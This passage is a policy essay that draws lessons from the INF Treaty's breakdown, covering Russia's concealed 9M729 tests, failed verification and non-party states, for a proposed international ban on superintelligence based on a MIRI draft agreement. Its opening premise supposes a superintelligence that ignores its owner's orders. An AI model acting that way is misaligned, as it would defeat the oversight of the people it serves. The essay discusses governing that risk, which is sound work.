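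Leaders who fear a weapon do not always give it up. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that left almost all their warheads untouched, because a bomb that is too dangerous to use can still deter an enemy. A superintelligence that ignored its owner's orders could not be held in reserve as a deterrent. If the first two beliefs are right, the case for giving up superintelligence is stronger than the case for giving up nuclear weapons.

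Governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of advanced AI, because an anxious rival might attack before it falls too far behind. He notes that AI companies have good reason to exaggerate it, since they need investors. When they promise that the next system will bring decisive power, they also make a ban look like a bigger sacrifice to their own government.

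## How the treaty broke down, and whether an AI agreement would last longer

A government that gives up a weapon needs its rival to keep doing without it too. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, but according to the United States, Russia spent the last 11 testing and then deploying a missile the treaty banned.

### Missiles that Moscow had given away

Washington first had serious doubts in March 1990, over undeclared SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow did not confirm that it had sent them until an East German news report prompted Washington to ask, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

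American intelligence had no reliable count of Soviet SS-23 missiles, so it could not tell that any were missing from the Soviet declarations. In *The SS-23 Issue*, a statement for the Congressional Record, Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990) pointed out that a 1988 Pentagon publication had put the Soviet stock at over 75. The Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the treaty and another 39 when the treaty took effect.

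The three countries were not parties to the treaty, so the United States had no right to demand that they give up the missiles. American officials were still offering to help destroy them seven years later, according to Arms Control Today's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

### A missile tested in two halves

The right to inspect expired in May 2001, and after that each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. The next year the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so it could build defences prohibited by that treaty.

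By 2007 Vladimir Putin was complaining that countries near Russia's borders were building missiles that the INF Treaty barred Russia from having. Sergei Ivanov, a senior Russian official, told Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Putin also threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. That October the United States and Russia jointly supported opening the treaty to every country with missiles of the kind it banned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), no other country joined.

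Russia had probably already begun work on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, dated the start to the mid-2000s in a November 2018 press briefing. His statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, explains how Russia hid the violation. Russia first tested the 9M729 to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher on land, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km, which was legal for a ground-launched missile. Only someone who knew that both launchers had fired the same missile could tell that Russia was breaking the treaty.

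A cruise missile's range is also hard to judge from one flight, because the missile can turn or stop short with fuel left. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that officials had known about the tests since 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

| Date | What happened | Years after the first test |
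|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile at Kapustin Yar | 0 |
| Late 2011 | American officials tell Congress about their concerns | 3 |
| May 2013 | They raise the matter with Russia | 5 |
| July 2014 | They accuse Russia publicly | 6 |
| November 2016 | The treaty's commission discusses the dispute | 8 |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 8 |
| December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers agree that Russia has broken the treaty | 10 |
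| August 2019 | The United States withdraws | 11 |

Some Republicans suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet so that the Senate would approve New START in 2010. Christopher Ford (2025), in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, says that people who worked on the intelligence told him otherwise, and that establishing the facts had simply taken a long time. Ford was a Republican Senate staffer in those years and later handled arms control at Trump's National Security Council, so he had no political reason to defend Obama.

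Politics, rather than technical difficulty, explains the slow response to Russia's violation after 2011. Obama's officials wanted to bring Russia back into compliance and did little to punish it. Allies were also slow to respond. Washington could show all its evidence to Britain but not to France or Germany, and Ford thinks those two governments preferred to ignore the violation rather than admit that the treaty had failed. French officials hinted that they might agree with Washington if it let France into the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, but Washington declined.

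### Why the dispute procedure failed

Russia denied everything and made accusations of its own:

| What Russia objected to | Russia's argument | The American answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence launchers in Romania, with more planned for Poland | American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher, the Mk-41 | The version on land lacked the software and equipment to fire them |
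| Armed drones | They met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift | A drone comes back and can fly again |
| Target missiles for testing defences | Some used old intercontinental missile engines and flew about 1,000 km | They had never carried weapons, and the treaty allowed old engines for research |

Russia's most serious complaint was about the launchers. The treaty did not require the land version of the Mk-41 to look different from the naval one, so Russia had only Washington's word that the land version could not fire a Tomahawk. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land. The test shows that Russia had reason to ask about the launchers in Romania, though it doesn't prove that they could have fired one.

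The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which was supposed to settle such questions, had not met since 2000. The United States called meetings for November 2016, when Russia was about to deploy the missile, and December 2017, but neither settled anything. The commission could reach an agreement only if both governments consented, and Russia had little reason to admit a violation it had worked so hard to hide.

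American secrecy made it easier for Russia to deny the violation. For years the United States would not publicly name the missile, and outside experts guessed wrong about which one it was. Russia said it had seen no evidence, while its diplomats pressed for details. Coats thought those details would show them how the Americans had found out. Ford published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in November 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed, but said it had flown less than 480 km when tested at its maximum range.

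In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania were harmless. The Americans refused because they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it, and they demanded that Russia destroy it. Evidence of its range came later, from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had fired 9M729s at it 23 times since August, and that the missiles had hit targets more than 1,200 km away.

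The political scientists Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that permanent inspections might have saved the treaty by making the violation harder to deny. Inspections would probably have helped, but the 1987 rules would not have been enough, because they put Americans permanently at only one Soviet factory, Votkinsk, which made ballistic missiles. To settle the dispute over the 9M729 cruise missile, inspectors would have needed new rights, such as the right to examine its fuel tank and to compare the missiles Russia fired from the two launchers.

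An earlier dispute suggests that political will mattered more. In 1983 American intelligence found a Soviet radar in Siberia that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but stopped building it in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began to dismantle it in 1990. It helped that the radar was too big to hide, but Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington. By 2014, the year Putin annexed Crimea, he evidently did not want them enough to give up his missile.

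### Russian cheating and Chinese missiles

When Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, he blamed Russia's violation and China's freedom to build missiles the treaty banned. About 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party, according to Blair and Schwartz.

Some evidence suggests that China was the stronger reason. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the Russian violation gave Moscow no "significant military advantage". American forces already had missiles on ships and aircraft that could reach the same targets. After the treaty ended, the US Army sent its new ground-launched missiles to Asia and the Pacific before stationing any in Germany.

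But China had been building these missiles for many years while the United States stayed in the treaty. Until late 2018 the Trump administration's stated policy was to save the treaty, and in 2017 it offered to stop developing its own missile if Russia destroyed the 9M729. Russian cheating also gave Washington a legal case for leaving and helped it win NATO's support. Without the cheating, Trump could still have used the withdrawal clause, but he would have been ending a treaty that his allies valued and that Russia was obeying.

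Russian cheating was therefore the main cause of the treaty's breakdown, and China's build-up made Washington less willing to keep trying to save it. China may have influenced Moscow as well, if Ivanov was being frank with Gates in 2007. But American intelligence thought Russia intended the 9M729 mainly for targets in Europe.

### The missiles since 2019

After the United States withdrew, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned types in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments dismissed the promise because Russia already had one such missile, the 9M729, in service. In 2020 he offered inspections to show that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for visits to the American launchers in Romania and Poland. Washington said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits, but Russia invaded Ukraine the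 next month and the talks stopped.

The US Army's new Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, went to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. Typhon uses a version of the Mk-41, the launcher that Moscow had complained about. Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, and TASS reported it as saying that the conditions for the moratorium had vanished. Liang (2025) notes in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that by then Russia may have had five battalions of 9M729s.

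Russia also has a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which it first fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) estimates that it can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 km. Lewis's small team used commercial satellite pictures to find the missile's probable base, a former airfield in Belarus five kilometres from the Russian border. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). In October, RIA Novosti's *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"* (2026) described the missile as already stationed there and defending the western edge of Russia's military alliance.

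NATO has responded much more slowly in Germany. Under Biden, the United States planned to station a battalion with Tomahawks there. In May 2026 Trump announced cuts to American forces in Germany, which seemed to cancel the plan, and *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (Höller, 2026) reported that Germany's attempt to buy Typhons was also failing. By July the purchase was going ahead again. *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had agreed it with Washington at a NATO summit. But the first German Tomahawk is due in 2031, two years later than expected, according to internal documents described in *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (Großwald, 2026).

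### Countries and companies outside an AI agreement

The INF Treatygradually weakened as countries outside it acquired the missiles it banned. In 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister said that almost 30 countries had such missiles. Each new missile made the treaty less attractive to the United States and Russia, which still had to obey it.

Countries that do not join could do more damage to a ban on superintelligence than to the INF Treaty. Indian and Pakistani missiles did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from destroying their own. But if MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, one determined country outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

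The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that countries outside an AI agreement would struggle to get advanced AI chips. Dozens of countries could build or buy missiles, whereas these chips depend on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If those countries and China all joined, they could refuse to supply anyone who stayed out, and the outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help. They would sanction countries that refused to join and, if those countries came close to superintelligence, launch cyberattacks against them and seize or destroy their hardware.

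Private companies also pose a problem that the INF negotiators did not face. Missile factories worked to government orders, but AI companies sell to the public and can lobby against an agreement that lets foreign rivals undercut them. MIRI suggests that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. A company might also move its work abroad, or its best researchers might leave. MIRI's draft would therefore forbid a member's citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, a rule meant to close the kind of loophole that the SS-23s in Eastern Europe exposed. The draft also provides for paying former AI developers to do safer work.

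This is a serious plan, and control over chips gives it an advantage that the INF Treaty never had. It is weakest when pressure on a country fails. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world deals with a country that defies international rules, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. On MIRI's own assumptions, the world could not survive a North Korean superintelligence the way it has survived those weapons. MIRI also cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, but sabotage would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement, such as Russia.

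Open-weight models would also give outsiders a head start. A country with few chips might be unable to train a leading model from scratch, but it could download the best one published before the agreement and improve it. MIRI expects that running high-end models at scale would be too expensive for outsiders, but that would limit their businesses more than it would limit a small secret project. The longer companies keep publishing models before an agreement, the less work such a project would have left to do.

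### Rules that age

The SS-20 missile changed little during the six years of INF talks. AI negotiators could not count on their technology changing so little. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after six years a training run could achieve what would have taken 729 (3⁶) times as many calculations when the talks opened. A limit on training calculations that looked strict in the first draft would by then allow far more capable models.

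For most of those six years, however, the two sides were in political deadlock. After Gorbachev separated the missiles from the dispute over missile defence in February 1987, they signed the treaty in just over nine months and brought it into force about six months later. Negotiators can move even faster if they agree to cover less. In July 1963, negotiators finished the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests.

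Governments can also stop an activity before they agree on a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while they discussed a ban. No inspectors monitored the pause, which lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union suddenly began a long series of tests that it had evidently been preparing. Rival states could pause large training runs just as quickly, but either side could also resume them suddenly.

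A treaty's rules can also become outdated. By the 2000s the United States was flying armed drones of a kind nobody had in 1987, and the treaty's wording fitted them awkwardly. In 1988 American senators spotted another weakness. The treaty judged a new ballistic missile by its longest test flight, so Moscow could test one beyond 5,500 km a single time, call it intercontinental and then aim it at Europe. The chief American negotiator admitted that this would be legal. In 2012 Russia tested the RS-26 to about 5,800 km and then twice, in 2012 and 2013, to about 2,050 km. Washington never declared the RS-26 a violation. According to the US government, Russia's Oreshnik missile is based on it.

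AI companies would have similar reasons to design around a limit. They could stay just below the permitted number of calculations and make their models more capable in other ways, such as by letting a model work longer on each answer. Blair and Schwartz would address such changes with a clause that lets either party demand a renegotiation and ends the treaty if the talks fail. For AI, such a clause might be worse than an outdated rule, because a government that wanted to leave could demand changes it knew the other would refuse.

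MIRI's draft would let the agreement's technical body tighten limits on training runs, chip clusters and research immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. The INF Treaty allowed amendments only if both governments agreed and ratified them. MIRI's method is much better suited to AI, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept in advance that officials may ban work that was legal the day before.

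### How soon a violation matters

The United States could take eleven years to deal with the 9M729 missile without serious harm to its security. The four battalions that Russia was thought to have in 2019 carried about 64 missiles, and Russia had many other ways to hit the same targets. Breakout, in which one side breaks or leaves an agreement and gains a banned capability before the other can respond, therefore gave Russia only a modest advantage.

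An agreement survives cheating most easily when the other parties can notice it, agree on what they have seen and respond before the cheat achieves its aim. Under the INF Treaty, the response came too late. Russia deployed its 9M729 missile eight years after first testing it, and the United States did not test a ground-launched missile in response until 2019. The delay did little harm because the missiles mattered so little. With AI, a cheat might need much less time and gain much more. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft, even 1,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in three years, whereas five years passed before American officials raised the 9M729 with Moscow.

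Governments would probably act faster if they thought their survival was at stake, and MIRI's draft provides for inspections within 24 hours of a credible warning. But they would then be acting on weaker evidence. The Russian tests in 2008 were consistent with a legal naval missile, so an immediate accusation could have been wrong. A suspicious data centre could be equally ambiguous, and under MIRI's draft the response might end in sabotage or an attack.

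The usual response to cheating, building the same kind of weapon, is also less useful for AI. In 2017 the Trump administration began work on its own missile, stopping short of the flight tests that the treaty banned. Ford says this response "fails well", because even if the cheating state doesn't back down, the other side ends up with a weapon that deters it. A government that responded to a rival's secret superintelligence project by starting its own would double the number of projects that could go wrong. This is why MIRI relies on stopping the offender instead. That might work against a small country, but if the offender were the United States or China, only the other would be strong enough to try.

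### Whether an agreement has to last

The INF Treaty can also be judged by what it prevented while it worked. For about 25 years after the last SS-20 was destroyed, neither Washington nor Moscow is known to have deployed a missile of the banned kind in Europe. Ford, who saw the treaty collapse from inside the government, tells his students that "20 years of Kremlin compliance isn't nothing", and credits the treaty with helping to end the Cold War.

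An AI agreement might not need to last as long as the INF Treaty did. MIRI wants to halt work on superintelligence only until researchers know how to control it and governments can prevent its misuse. If that took ten years, an agreement that collapsed in its fifteenth year would have lasted long enough. The INF-range missiles that people wanted in 2019 were much like those wanted in 1979, but ten years of safety research could make a later AI race less dangerous than an earlier one.

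The value of the delay would depend on how quickly the race resumed. After the INF Treaty ended, the US Army took almost five years to send its first Typhon abroad, and Germany may wait until 2031 for its first Tomahawk. Chips that companies had been using legally under an AI agreement could start a forbidden training run within days. These chips would probably be better and more numerous than today's, so developers might quickly make much of the progress that the agreement had prevented. The INF Treaty required only six months' notice and a statement of reasons from a country that wanted to leave. To prevent a quick restart, MIRI's draft would require the country to first spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, but a government determined to race would have every reason to ignore these terms.
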